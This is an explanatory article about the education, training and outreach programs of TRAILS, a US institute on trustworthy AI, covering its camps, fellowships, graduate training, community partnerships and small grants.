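# Education, training and public engagement at TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society

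## What is TRAILS, and why does a research institute run education programs?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, or TRAILS, is a research institute in the United States that studies when people should trust artificial intelligence and what would make it trustworthy. The University of Maryland, George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University take part. Its funding comes from two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Besides its research in computing, law and the social sciences, TRAILS holds summer camps for schoolchildren and supports graduate students. In March 2026 it also awarded 11 small grants, called the Broader Impact Awards, for education, outreach and governance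 projects with groups such as teachers, families and librarians.

### Launch, funding and partners

TRAILS dates from 4 May 2023, when the University of Maryland announced a $20 million award for the institute in *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). It was one of seven new AI institutes sharing $140 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF announces 7 new National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. NSF and NIST jointly fund TRAILS.

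Hal Daumé III, the Maryland computer scientist who directs TRAILS, described the bid's slow start to a reporter in *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness* (Castillo, 2023). NSF had turned down an earlier proposal from Maryland, and a year later Daumé found applying again too much work. The year after that, he was undecided until David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW, suggested a joint bid that would include Morgan State. The group chose public participation in AI as its theme and then had a day-long interview with the funders, which Daumé remembered as among the most intense four or five hours of his life.

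The award runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. The first instalment was $2.25 million. By 10 September 2025, a little under halfway through the award, the government had legally committed $17,190,049, or about 86 percent of the $20 million, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, an entry in a database of federal grants. The lower figure of $7.6 million in the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* is an earlier running total.

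TRAILS states on its About page that no university receives a majority of the budget. Maryland brings machine learning, GW brings law, policy and systems engineering, and Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, brings the design of teaching materials and close study of communities. Cornell had a supporting role at the launch, mainly through Valerie Reyna, who studies human judgment, and TRAILS now counts it as a full partner. Other participants include DataedX Group, a company that Brandeis Marshall founded and runs, and Planet Word, a museum of language in Washington, D.C. TRAILS also lists Arthur AI, Checkstep, FinRegLab and Techstars.

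TRAILS divides its research into four areas. At Maryland, Katie Shilton leads the work on participation in AI design and Tom Goldstein leads the work on algorithms. At GW, Broniatowski studies how people make sense of AI systems and Susan Ariel Aaronson studies governance. Education is part of all four, and when the institute launched, Virginia Byrne of Morgan State took charge of community projects on AI and education.

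### What NSF asked for

One reason TRAILS runs camps and courses is that the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for them. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), which set the rules of the competition TRAILS won, required every applicant to address the training of undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Applicants could also include community colleges and "public understanding of AI", and were asked to widen participation by groups under-represented in science and engineering. Because the same rules applied even to an institute for AI in farming, the existence of education programs at TRAILS is weak evidence of any special conviction about teaching. Better evidence would come from what TRAILS promised to teach, and to whom.

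In the award abstract, the applicants committed to creating courses for "various markets", from secondary school to executive education, and to involving people ranging from schoolchildren to congressional staff. They particularly emphasized basic AI education for "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". Researchers would learn from these communities as well as teach them, and would recruit some of their members into AI research and help them stay in the field.

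The abstract contains no enrolment targets and no measure of learning. It provides for ethnographers to study the institute, but they study how technical choices affect governance, not what students learn from a camp or course. Anyone judging the education work against the award therefore has little more than a list of audiences to use.

### Trust, and the right amount of it

In Roadmap's interview *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, Daumé gives a working definition of trust. Trusting someone roughly means being willing to turn something over to them when doing so carries a real risk, so trust is not involved where nothing can go wrong. For example, a driver who follows Google Maps trusts it not to send the car into a river.

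In the launch release, Daumé said that people often "overtrust" AI by relying on it for things it cannot do, and may hand their own power to systems that do not act in their interest. Daumé said they also "undertrust" it and avoid systems that would have helped them. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 19 in 20 questions about school arithmetic but only half of the questions about local housing law. A tenant who accepts every answer overtrusts it on the law, while one who refuses its help with fractions after seeing it fail on the law undertrusts it on arithmetic. People therefore need to judge how much to trust a particular system on a particular task, rather than trust or distrust "AI" in general.

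Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. Trustworthy AI deserves the trust of its users and the people it affects because it is reliable, explainable, fair and accountable. The National Science Foundation rules require transparency, accountability and explainability in addition to reliability. TRAILS's *Our Mission* describes trustworthy systems as those that users, developers and deployers "see as accountable, responsible, and unbiased". Taken literally, this makes trustworthiness a matter of reputation, so a biased system with good publicity could count as trustworthy.

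TRAILS's goal is ambiguous in the same way. The institute says its research will increase trust in AI over time. But if the aim is calibrated trust, good teaching should reduce trust when learners start out trusting a poor system too much. If a survey finds that trust rose after a workshop, the workshop may have succeeded or failed, and finding out which requires comparing the learners' trust with the system's actual performance.

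Three more terms recur in the education work. AI literacy is the ability to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. Critical AI literacy adds questions about power, such as who builds a system, who benefits from it and whom it harms. Participatory design, or co-design, means designing a system or a curriculum together with the people who will use it or be affected by it.

### How teaching might change AI

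TRAILS's leaders have explained in interviews and announcements why education should make AI more trustworthy. Their reasons concern the people who build AI, the people the field has left out, and the general public.

In AI or Not's *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, a podcast episode from a TRAILS conference in early 2025, Daumé explained that he is an engineer, not a sociologist or lawyer, and is not going to earn five more doctorates. He can instead work with people who know those fields, and the plan was to start graduate students on that habit early by giving each fellow supervisors from several disciplines. For undergraduates, he wanted to rebuild the introductory AI course. He taught a version that colleagues at Berkeley had written in 2007, and so little had changed that he could still hand out practice exams from 2010. Fairness and social effects mostly appeared in a separate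 ethics class. Daumé told Castillo that they belonged in the basic material, and that he hoped to share the new course worldwide so other universities could copy it. Graduates would then take the practice into their jobs.

It is doubtful that graduates can always apply this training in their jobs. In the Roadmap interview, Daumé also said that academics can take on important work that companies skip because it doesn't increase profits. A graduate who joins one of those companies gives up much of that freedom. Training may teach her to notice that a model treats two groups of applicants differently, but her employer decides whether she gets time to fix it. To show that graduates apply what they learned, someone would have to observe them at work.

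Wider participation has a different rationale, which Daumé gave in the same interview: "People are very unlikely to trust things that they have no say in." His example was OpenAI, which he described as a couple of hundred people of fairly similar background whose decisions affect a great many others. Education could widen participation by bringing new people into the profession and by preparing people who will never write code to contribute when a developer asks a community what it wants from a system.

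Both depend on things that may not happen. A camp has to lead to a degree and then to a job in AI, and a fourteen-year-old who attended in 2023 will only be about nineteen when the award ends. New designers then have to make different choices from the old ones, inside firms with the same customers and investors. And when developers consult a community, the consultation has to change the product. Otherwise it might raise people's trust in the system without making the system more trustworthy. TRAILS is still working out how to tell the difference. The University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*, from March 2026, almost three years after the launch, includes a grant for Shilton and María Isabel Magaña to create measures of success for participatory AI projects.

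Educating the public is meant to help people calibrate their trust in AI and to give them a voice in its governance. Daumé made a version of the first argument in *TRAILS Announces Third Round of Seed Funding* (2025), published by UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute that handles TRAILS's administration. He said that if people do not understand AI and do not see in it what they care about, they will not trust it and so will not want to use it. This covers only people who trust AI too little. People who trust it too much need to understand it so that they rely on it less.

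The clearest statement on governance came from Amy Cyphert, a guest at the 2025 conference who teaches law at West Virginia University. She told the AI or Not audience that nobody has to understand every part of AI to have an informed opinion and "a seat at the table" where a workplace, a town or a state decides how to use it. She suggested starting with the AI policies of one's own university or employer. Her claim is modest and believable, but people can take part only if the decision-makers include them. For example, a librarian who understands AI search well has no influence on a purchasing decision that the county makes without asking her.

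Whether AI literacy leads to calibrated trust is still an open question for TRAILS. In August 2026 it funded a study by Robin Butler, Vishnu Kumar and Hassanatu Blake of how participatory learning affects AI literacy and trust, in which students will help design a certificate in public health AI. In the same round it funded Broniatowski and Reyna to investigate why people react differently to the same AI success or failure. They suspect that values are part of the reason, and will test whether explanations that fit a person's worldview rebuild trust better than technical detail does. If they are right, a lesson on how language models work may do little to change many people's trust. According to its *Education* page, TRAILS is also still validating its AI literacy curriculum and assessments, which means checking that they do what they should. Until that is done, even a good before-and-after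 comparison will be hard to interpret. A baseline survey cannot by itself show what a program changed, because participants fill it in before the program starts.

To calibrate their trust in an AI system, learners also need a measure of how reliable it is. When TRAILS began, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in the University of Maryland release that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited.

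Daumé does not think that informed individuals are enough. He told Roadmap that when an 18-wheeler passes him on the highway, he trusts it although he knows nothing about the driver, because he knows that there is a licensing process, insurance, regulation of how trucks are built, and a phone number on the back to call if something goes wrong. On this view, most everyday trust rests on institutions, and people seldom inspect what they rely on. Education might help create such institutions for AI by producing citizens who demand them and officials who can run them, but it cannot replace them.

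### A change in the stated aims

TRAILS used to describe its education work in the language of inclusion. On an earlier page, *Education & Outreach*, TRAILS described its goal as a "diverse, inclusive national hub" of trustworthy AI researchers. The high school program was for underrepresented communities, and its students would apply AI to real problems "with a social justice lens". Another passage discussed educational technology that had harmed students of color. The mission statement at the time included "centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI".

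On the newer About page, TRAILS says it will listen to, educate and recruit communities "to create equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI". Those aims no longer include marginalized voices. The institute's descriptions of itself to the press have changed in a similar way. In the 2023 release, it wanted AI to be driven by ethics, human rights and the views of marginalized communities. The July 2025 UMIACS announcement still included human rights, but alongside "tech innovation and competitiveness". Some of the older language remains. The current education page still refers to a "diverse pipeline" of citizens, researchers and professionals, and the August 2026 announcement looks forward to a more diverse public health workforce.

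TRAILS gives no reason for the new wording. In the meantime, its main funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), had changed its policy. In April 2025, the *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) said that efforts to broaden participation "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and must not favor some groups over others. The rule covers new and existing awards, and NSF has terminated grants it judged inconsistent with its priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion. The statement does not mention TRAILS.

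Under this rule, an NSF project may still reach out to groups such as girls or Black students, but only as part of recruitment that is open to everyone. NSF still welcomes partnerships with minority-serving institutions under the same guidance, so TRAILS can keep teaching and recruiting through Morgan State.

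## How does TRAILS train students and researchers?

TRAILS's programs teach people ranging from children of about nine to its own professors. They include high school camps, a summer fellowship for undergraduates, a research bootcamp for doctoral students, graduate courses and postdoctoral jobs. The youngest children mostly learn programming. In high school, students begin to consider when to trust an AI system, and from the undergraduate years onward they are more likely to work on such questions with people from other fields.

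### CodeBears and the TRAILS AI Camp

CodeBears is a summer coding camp at Morgan State, led by the computer scientist Naja Mack. The 2025 camp was for children entering grades 4 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 13). According to Morgan State University's *CodeBears Summer 2025*, undergraduates would teach them to work with LEGO and Sphero robots, small drones, Minecraft Education and the game-building tool Roblox Studio. In fall 2023, the university's Human-AI eXperience Lab also invited grades 5 to 8 to Morgan State University's *CodeBears Saturday Academy*, which required no computing experience.

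TRAILS's *Summer 2024 Education & Outreach Initiatives* lists AI among the subjects of the CodeBears camp, alongside robotics and computer science. The 2025 announcement refers only to coding, robotics and "emerging technologies". The camp therefore probably helps trustworthy AI indirectly, by interesting children in computing early. TRAILS described the 2024 camp as two weeks long but gave dates almost four weeks apart, 8 July to 2 August, so it may have run twice.

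The TRAILS AI Camp at the University of Maryland is much closer to the institute's research. TRAILS hosts it with Computing Catalyst, which runs computing programs for schoolchildren at the university. In 2024, the camp was called AI Summer Academy, lasted two weeks and took students entering grades 10 to 12. The 2026 camp lasted three weeks, with the first online. TRAILS opened it to students entering grades 10 and 11, and to some entering grade 9 who had finished CompSciConnect, a three-year computing program for middle schoolers, though Computing Catalyst's *TRAILS AI Camp* page lists grades 10 to 12 for 2026.

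The camp's current curriculum dates from January 2024, when its organizers overhauled it with TRAILS's support. Avery (2026) describes the change in *Informal STEM Learning as a Pathway to Youth's AI Literacy*, a study that also surveyed the campers. The organizers started from AI4K12, American guidelines that sort what schoolchildren should know about AI into five "big ideas". The new curriculum balances two of these, that computers can learn from data and that AI can affect society for better or worse. The other three are about how machines perceive the world, represent and reason about it, and interact with people.

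One case students discuss is Amazon's hiring algorithm, an experimental tool for rating job applicants that the company later abandoned. The tool had learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down applications from women. The bias came from the data rather than from a rule anyone had written, and it would have hurt women applying for jobs, so the case belongs to both big ideas.

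A student who knows only the first of them might suggest a poor remedy, such as training the tool on more résumés. If those came from the same company in the same years, the tool would learn the same preference more thoroughly. Someone has to decide what a good applicant is and whether past hiring is any guide to it. This reading fits Avery's account of the lessons, in which students explore datasets from real cases and discuss the transparency and fairness that decisions about people require. The organizers took the lesson format from a workshop model for mathematics classes, which emphasizes concepts, collaboration and mentoring by slightly older students.

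In the first week of the 2026 camp, students completed self-paced Python assignments online to prepare for the research. The next two weeks were in person. Each morning had a three-hour slot for discussions of trustworthy AI, small projects, field trips and guest speakers. In the afternoons, students worked in research groups for another three hours on small projects that combined the morning's material with a research mentor's own topic. Ten afternoons give a group at most 30 hours, which is long enough to try out a method on data someone else has prepared, but hardly enough for a study of their own.

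The 2024 camp began with 25 hours of online lessons in the fundamentals, and the students then chose among five group projects, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Summer Academy Empowers Future AI Innovators*. One group worked with engineers on teaching robots to predict how people will move through a crowd.

Another group, under the electrical engineer Sanghamitra Dutta, tried to find out why machine learning models make the decisions they do. TRAILS's project site for the camp gives hiring and lending as examples of decisions that people need to be able to explain before they can trust them. If a model refused someone a loan, for example, the students would try to work out which of the applicant's features, such as income or years in the same job, most influenced the decision. If it was the applicant's postcode, the bank would have a reason to rely on the model less, however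 accurate it had seemed.

The same students visited Planet Word, the language museum, for a session with Katie Shilton, who leads TRAILS's work on participation, and Marine Carpuat, who studies how people rely on imperfect machine translation. Over two weeks, students could meet both an engineer who examines the inner workings of models and researchers who study how people use them. Renee Sharma, who was about to enter tenth grade and came because of an interest in AI and life on a college campus, said afterwards that "just knowing how to code isn't enough".

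### High school camps in Washington and Baltimore

Ekundayo Shittu, an engineering professor at George Washington University (GW), ran a four-week workshop in 2024 for students in grades 10 to 12 with "impressive competence" in mathematics and data analysis. It paid them up to $800 for transport and lunch. GW's *Four-Week Summer Intensive Modeling Workshop for High School Students* lists spreadsheet models, programming, linear programming and, last, an introduction to AI. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how many buses to put on each route when a city owns only fifty. An undergraduate or doctoral student was to mentor the group, and one stated aim was to attract students to systems engineering.

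The 2026 camp that replaced it is about trustworthy AI and requires no advanced coding. Students still build models in Excel and use Python. They also use generative AI to frame problems and debug code, then compare its recommendations with human reasoning and their own models' results. At the end, according to TRAILS, they present a project and must explain its social impact as well as its technical results.

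The comparison helps students practice judging how much to trust AI. In the bus example, a student could ask a chatbot for a plan and then use Excel's Solver to calculate the best one. She would learn how far to rely on the chatbot for that kind of problem by seeing how close its plan comes to the best one, which she couldn't learn from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Few everyday uses of AI have a correct answer available to check against, so she would still have to learn what to do without one.

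The *AI & Analytics Camp at Morgan State University* teaches high school students about AI through business. Maxim Bushuev leads the camp at the university's business school in Baltimore, where it ran for five days in June 2026. Students practiced data analysis, built and presented team projects, and met people who work in technology and business. The camp also covered ethics, bias and privacy. Bushuev's earlier programs had reached more than 200 students and counselors.

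Shittu's and Bushuev's camps both received Broader Impact Awards in March 2026. Their organizers were designing the curricula with the Maryland AI Camp and hoped to eventually expand the program nationwide, the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science reported. In 2026, the GW camp already had the same dates, online first week and daily timetable as Maryland's, but the costs were very different.

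| Camp | Length | Open to | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBears, 2025 | Two weeks | Entering grades 4–8 | $300 fee, meals included |
| AI & Analytics Camp, 2026 | Five days | High school students aged 14–18 | Free, with lunch |
| TRAILS AI Camp, 2026 | Three weeks, the first online | Entering grades 10–11, or 10–12 according to Computing Catalyst | $600 fee, with need-based aid |
| GW camp, 2026 | Three weeks, the first online | High school students, 20 places | $300 paid to each student for transport and lunch |

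Without aid, a family would have been $900 better off choosing the GW camp over Maryland's. TRAILS does not explain the difference. If it takes a common curriculum to other cities, it will have to decide which of these models to copy, and that choice will affect who can attend.

### The undergraduate fellowship

TRAILS's undergraduate fellowship, TRAILS-SURF, is a full-time summer research job at the University of Maryland. It lasts ten weeks and pays $8,000, or $20 an hour for a 40-hour week. The call for applicants, *Interdisciplinary AI summer undergrad research opportunity* (2026), invited students from all majors and listed law, public policy, social science and design among the useful backgrounds. It also said that fellows must find and pay for their own housing, which is a serious expense for anyone who doesn't already live near College Park.

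Applicants for the 2024 fellowship had to choose two sample projects and explain in an essay what they would bring to a team working on them, according to TRAILS (2024). They also needed two letters of recommendation. TRAILS coordinated the fellowship with another Maryland summer program, in which undergraduates do research on algorithms and AI.

The sample projects show why a team might want a philosopher or a designer. One, which TRAILS calls effort-aware fairness, addresses a gap in the usual tests for bias, which use a person's current data and ignore how hard she worked to get there. For example, two loan applicants may have the same credit score, but one has always had it and the other raised hers from a much lower score over five years despite discrimination. Whether the bank owes the second applicant anything extra is a question for philosophy and law. A computer scientist then has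 to turn the answer into a formula and test it on records that follow people over time.

Another sample project is about trust between blind and sighted colleagues. People build trust partly through nonverbal cues, such as a nod, which a blind colleague may miss. The researchers want to design a physical AI device that conveys such cues in both directions. They first have to learn what each group values when working together. A third project is about how copyright law applies to generative AI.

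### The research bootcamp

Doctoral students have a ten-week summer bootcamp at GW, which TRAILS said in 2024 helps them define interdisciplinary problems and build prototypes. It also included workshops on equity, policy and science communication. The bootcamp is very probably the program that GW started as a "boot camp" in 2022, a year before TRAILS existed, and later called the Summer Incubator. The length and subject match, and Mitchell (2022), in *Summer Boot Camp Seeks to Kickstart New Research on 'Trustworthy' Artificial Intelligence*, names both Shittu and David Broniatowski, now TRAILS's deputy director, among the faculty. But a separate $3 million National Science Foundation grant funded the program, so TRAILS can take only part of the credit.

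*Building Interdisciplinarity in Engineering Doctoral Education* (Wortham, Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the teaching. The first two groups were doctoral students in computer science and systems engineering. Wortham and colleagues believe that people who design algorithms seldom learn to think about the organization that will use their algorithms, while systems engineers often take existing ways of working for granted. The instructors borrowed the design sprint, in which a team goes from a problem to a tested prototype in about five days, and extended it over a summer.

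The sprint opens with visits to places where people use AI or might soon do so. In 2022, the students went to a training ground for rescue workers in Fairfax County, Virginia, and looked into a concrete tube 30 inches wide under a pile of rubble. Back on campus, they sketched what they remembered. Some admitted that they were uncomfortable with the idea of building or recommending a model that would decide where to send a rescue team. In 2023, a group visited a Whole Foods shop without checkouts, where hundreds of cameras followed the customers and staff kept reshelving and retagging goods so that the system would work. After each visit, the students mapped on a whiteboard who was involved, what problem each person had and what role the technology played. The computer scientists and engineers therefore started from the same observations before turning to the literature in their own fields.

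They then spent two weeks reading about trust. Each student summarized at least ten articles in a table that recorded how the researchers defined, analyzed and measured trust. The exercise can expose a mismatch between the definition and the measurement. For example, a researcher might define trust as a willingness to take a risk but measure it by how often people accept a computer's advice, which some may do because they are in a hurry. The instructors wanted students to be able to say what they meant by trust in a particular setting, not to all settle on a single definition.

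Four weeks of prototyping followed, which went badly in places the first summer. Students had to find their own projects, and some spent much of the time deciding what to try. One student had no time for the independent project their advisor expected, and one advisor objected to a summer course separate from students' work as research assistants. For the second summer, the instructors agreed on projects with the advisors months in advance and paired students from different disciplines. Because advisors usually control doctoral students' funding and much of their time, the work across disciplines had to count as part of the students' jobs.

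An outside evaluator found that students had learned about each other's fields and improved at communication, teamwork and managing projects. The groups were small, with seven students in 2022, and Wortham and colleagues do not compare them with other doctoral students, who also tend to improve at these skills over time. The students' later joint work is more specific evidence. For example, a collaboration between students from different years led to a conference presentation on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's decision.

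The program has since expanded to more fields. Nine doctoral students from four disciplines took part in 2025, according to George Washington University's *Summer Incubator Challenges PhD Fellows to Address Real-World Interdisciplinary Problems* (2025). They visited a children's hospital, Washington's public transport authority and the research organization MITRE.

### Degrees and certificates

TRAILS says it supported the launch of a master's degree in AI at Maryland and a graduate certificate in AI at GW, both of which "robustly address AI trust and trustworthiness". That support could range from designing a course to lending a lecturer, so the two programs are weaker evidence of what TRAILS itself teaches than the camps it hosts. The programs may well outlast the camps, though, because a degree can continue after the institute's award ends in 2028.

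The public health certificate that TRAILS funded in August 2026 is easier to attribute to the institute. A team from Morgan State and Maryland is developing four courses on the responsible use of AI in public health. According to TRAILS, students will help design them alongside faculty and public health professionals. One difficulty with participatory design is that students can say what confuses them or what they hope to do at work, but cannot easily know which parts of an unfamiliar subject they will need. The professionals are there partly to provide that knowledge.

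### Student affiliates, postdoctoral researchers and faculty

Besides its Student Leadership Council, TRAILS has student affiliates, who must be working on a TRAILS project with one of its faculty members. They agree to attend at least six events a year and help run at least two in return for access to shared spaces and closed events, according to TRAILS's *Get Involved* page. The events include seminars, workshops and an annual symposium, so a computer science student may regularly hear about work in other fields.

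Morgan State University's *The Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) Institute* lists 21 student affiliates. Twelve of the 13 undergraduates study computer science, and the other studies mechatronics. Six of the eight graduate students are in education. An undergraduate there would therefore encounter other fields mainly through the graduate students or the faculty, who include a sociologist, two philosophers and a specialist in community health.

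Postdoctoral researchers have more freedom to combine fields. In its first call in 2023, TRAILS offered one- or two-year posts at Maryland and George Washington University (GW) to people with their own research agendas, preferring agendas that overlapped with the work of several faculty members. A later two-year post at GW involved independent research across several departments and helping to mentor graduate and undergraduate students. Such posts suit researchers whose questions span departments, although many of the academic jobs they apply for afterwards will be in a single department.

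Other posts are more closely supervised. George Washington University's *Postdoctoral Associate* post involves running experiments and publishing the results under faculty supervision, and again includes mentoring. In April 2026 the university advertised another *Postdoctoral Associate* (2026) post, on AI and meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. TRAILS and GW's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics would jointly supervise that researcher.

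TRAILS also trains its faculty and collaborators through a three-day workshop held every year by Brandeis Marshall's company, DataedX Group. DataedX lists the workshop under "Equity Development", but the description is mostly about classrooms: what tools such as ChatGPT can do, how an instructor can still find out what a student knows without help from those tools, and how to think about cheating. Law and engineering professors both face this problem because chatbots can write essays and code.

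## How does TRAILS reach teachers, families and the public?

Most people will never attend a TRAILS camp or take one of its courses. The institute mostly reaches them through people they already trust, such as a pastor, a child's teacher or a librarian. A mother who has never met a university researcher has little basis for judging one who offers to teach her daughter about AI, but she may have known her pastor for years. He can tell her whether the organizers are decent people, though probably not whether they are right about AI. These trusted people therefore need to learn about AI too, and several TRAILS projects train them.

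### Tech on the Block

The fullest example is Tech on the Block, a free summer program about AI in Prince George's County, Maryland. In August 2024, 18 girls entering grades 5 to 8 attended for two weeks, most of them Black or Latina. Rabaan's *Enacting Collaborative Agency through Critical AI Literacy* reports that University of Maryland researchers designed the program over ten months of weekly work with Metamorphosis, a local faith-oriented nonprofit. Metamorphosis recruited the families and helped run the sessions. The first week was at a church and the second on campus, according to *The “Tech on the Block” Summer Youth Program*, a page by CREeD Collective, the Maryland research group behind the program.

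Rabaan, a postdoctoral researcher who helped lead the work, divides the program into five stages. The girls first focused on themselves, writing in sketchbooks and agreeing on rules for their classroom. Next they discussed who benefits from AI, whom it leaves out, how it affects the environment and what they would demand from people in power.

In the third stage, the girls trained their own AI systems with Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that learns to sort images from examples the user provides. One girl taught it to tell sandals from shoes. The girls collected the pictures themselves and saw how their choices changed the tool's accuracy. If every sandal in the pictures lay on carpet and every shoe on tile, for example, the tool might learn to recognize the floor, and would then mistake a shoe on carpet for a sandal. A girl who has caused such an error and fixed it with better pictures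 has good reason to ask what data went into systems she didn't build. The girls also reworded prompts for generative AI, compared the results and argued about why some were biased.

They then wrote interview questions about racial injustice, policing, representation and bias in AI. After practicing on one another, they interviewed parents, caregivers and other community members, and revised their designs based on the answers. Finally, they sketched ideas, compared them with AI-generated images, and made 3D models and zines (small homemade magazines). One zine was about how fairer AI and new policies might reduce harm from guns. The girls presented their work at a public showcase.

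This is a fairly pure form of critical AI literacy, but the girls discussed exclusion and injustice before they tested any system, which may have shaped what they noticed. Such discussion prepares students to spot biased results. They also need practice recognizing when a tool is reliable enough to use, or they may trust AI too little.

Parents also had to take part. They attended an orientation and two workshops intended to get families talking about AI, each three hours long instead of the two originally scheduled. In TRAILS's *Building Trust in AI, One Block at a Time*, Pastor Mike Dickson of Metamorphosis recalled that parents worried about privacy during recruitment, and that the organizers heard the question "Are you trying to program our kids?" Enrolling also meant joining a research study, with classroom observations and interviews, which made some parents more uncomfortable.

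Sheena Erete, a Maryland professor who helps lead the project, replied that organizers have to earn trust through relationships and shared decisions. When people a community finds credible help decide how to teach AI, she said, the community comes to own it. Her reply addresses the worry about who controls the lessons better than the worry about research, because a mother can help choose the activities and still not want a stranger taking notes on her daughter. The most suspicious parents presumably kept their children at home, so the families who came were those who had needed little persuading or whom Metamorphosis had persuaded.

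### The planned handover

In 2025, TRAILS gave the team a seed grant to expand the program. Researchers from Maryland and Morgan State would update the curriculum with parents and program providers, and Metamorphosis would recruit participants and hire mentors. A second nonprofit, BCAUSEICAN, would run the youth program. It is based in nearby Greenbelt and teaches young people about coding and the stock market, including simulated day trading, according to Idealist's *BCAUSEICAN INC*. BCAUSEICAN was to take full ownership of the finished curriculum and use it in its own 2026 summer programs.

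The partners still advertised a joint program for summer 2026. CREeD Collective's *Tech on the Block* describes a collaboration among BCAUSEICAN, Metamorphosis and researchers from both universities, held on the Maryland campus from 27 July to 7 August. The TRAILS grant paid for it, the university's ethics board had approved it as research, and families sent their questions to a university address. BCAUSEICAN may also have used the curriculum in its own classes, but TRAILS has not reported that it did. As of late October 2026, no headline on TRAILS's *News* page was about the 2026 program.

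Money may be one obstacle to a full handover. The 2026 program was free for families and included two Friday community nights with dinner, childcare and Spanish interpretation. These services make it much easier for a parent with a job and a younger child to attend, but without the grant, BCAUSEICAN would have to find another way to pay for them.

The partners also changed the program for 2026. Boys could now enroll, in separate classrooms from the girls, and the planned activities included coding a language model in Scratch, a programming language for children. The organizers promised to cover AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. As in 2024, families had to take part in research to enroll. Each child had to complete two surveys and a group interview, and each parent two surveys and an interview.

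### The Broader Impact Awards

In March 2026, TRAILS extended this approach to more groups with its 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each. Together they cost at most $275,000, less than 1.4 percent of the institute's $20 million. Two went to high school camps and one to a project on measuring the success of participatory AI. The table lists the other eight, with the plans that the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science reported.

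| Audience | Leader | Planned activity | Planned product for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community colleges | Krishna Bista, Morgan State | Online seminars and participatory design exercises | A collection of tools for adopting AI responsibly |
| Social studies teachers | Sarah McGrew, Maryland, and Virginia Byrne, Morgan State | Writing and trying out lessons on judging AI-generated text and media | The lessons |
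| Trainee teachers and their mentors | Martha James, Morgan State | A four-day workshop on judging AI's accuracy, fairness and risks | None announced |
| Young children learning to read | Valerie Riggs, Morgan State | Lessons with an AI tutor and a human educator | Guidance for using the method more widely |
| Families of children in special education | Elizabeth Morgan, Morgan State | Workshops in California and Maryland on using AI to seek support from schools | A public toolkit |
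| Public librarians | Ryan O'Grady, Maryland | Training on AI search, with focus groups and surveys | Revised training materials |
| General public | Jordan Boyd-Graber, Maryland | Team contests in writing questions and judging AI's answers | A game show |
| Small and midsize organizations | Brandeis Marshall, DataedX Group | Assessing the risks of their own AI tools | The assessment toolkit |

Few results are available so far, and none of TRAILS's headlines up to late October 2026 is about what the awards achieved. This is not very surprising, since *Morgan State DASLP Faculty Receive TRAILS Awards for Trustworthy AI Projects* (Morgan State University, 2026) describes the projects by Bista, Byrne and Morgan as summer projects.

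Training a teacher can have a large effect for the money because she teaches new students every year. McGrew and Byrne planned to fit their lessons to existing curriculum standards so that teachers could cover AI without dropping something else. The lessons fit naturally into social studies, where students already learn to ask who wrote a source and why. For example, a class might try to find the origin of a quotation in a chatbot's account of a famous strike.

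James's workshop pairs each trainee with an experienced teacher. A trainee who learned about AI on her own might find that her mentor, who largely decides what happens in the classroom, banned it or had no interest in it. If they have studied together, they can at least try the same things. James's project focuses particularly on schools with few resources.

Riggs's project mainly uses AI to teach reading, rather than teaching children about AI. Children work with an AI tutor that adapts to them, and one educator for every four children provides emotional support. Riggs will measure their reading, their engagement and their trust in AI-assisted teaching. A rise in trust would be good only if the tutor teaches well. Higher reading scores alone would not show that it does, because children often improve when an adult works with them in a small group. Measuring the AI's effect would require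 a comparison with similar children who have the same adult support but no AI tutor.

Bista's seminars have the most detailed public record. TRAILS's *AI Learning Labs for Community Colleges* lists three 90-minute Zoom sessions between 28 May and 18 June 2026, with Muddassir Siddiqi, president of the College of DuPage, as keynote speaker. The sessions were for college leaders, professors, students and scholars, and STAR Scholars' *AI Learning Labs for Community Colleges* advertised the series as global. Four and a half hours gives such a mixed audience little time to design anything, so the collection of tools may be more useful than the sessions.

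TRAILS has an online library called *Trustworthy AI Resources*. It includes UNESCO's lists of what teachers and students should know about AI, and nine lessons on trustworthy AI from Meharry's School of Applied Computational Sciences. The selection is uneven, since two of the four free courses are mostly about SQL, a language for querying databases.

The University of Maryland's libraries and teaching center created an online module on AI literacy in 2023, and TRAILS reports that Daumé and Shilton helped develop it. More than 350 Maryland courses and 120 universities have used it, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Libraries’ AI Literacy Module Adopted by 120-Plus Universities Worldwide*. It probably helped that students work through the module by themselves, because instructors can assign it without being experts on AI. The module is more the university's work than TRAILS's, but Bista and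 McGrew could copy the format.

Morgan's workshops are for parents negotiating with a school over an individualized education program (IEP) or a 504 plan. An IEP is a legal document setting out the special education a child will receive, and a 504 plan lists changes, such as extra time in tests, that let a disabled child take part in ordinary classes. A parent may be seeing one of these documents for the first time, even though school staff write them regularly. A chatbot could explain an evaluation in plain language or help her prepare questions for a meeting. It could also misstate the law, and a parent who uploads the evaluation gives a company private information about her child. A good toolkit would have to cover both problems. NCEED, the Morgan State center where Morgan works, reports that she received the full $25,000.

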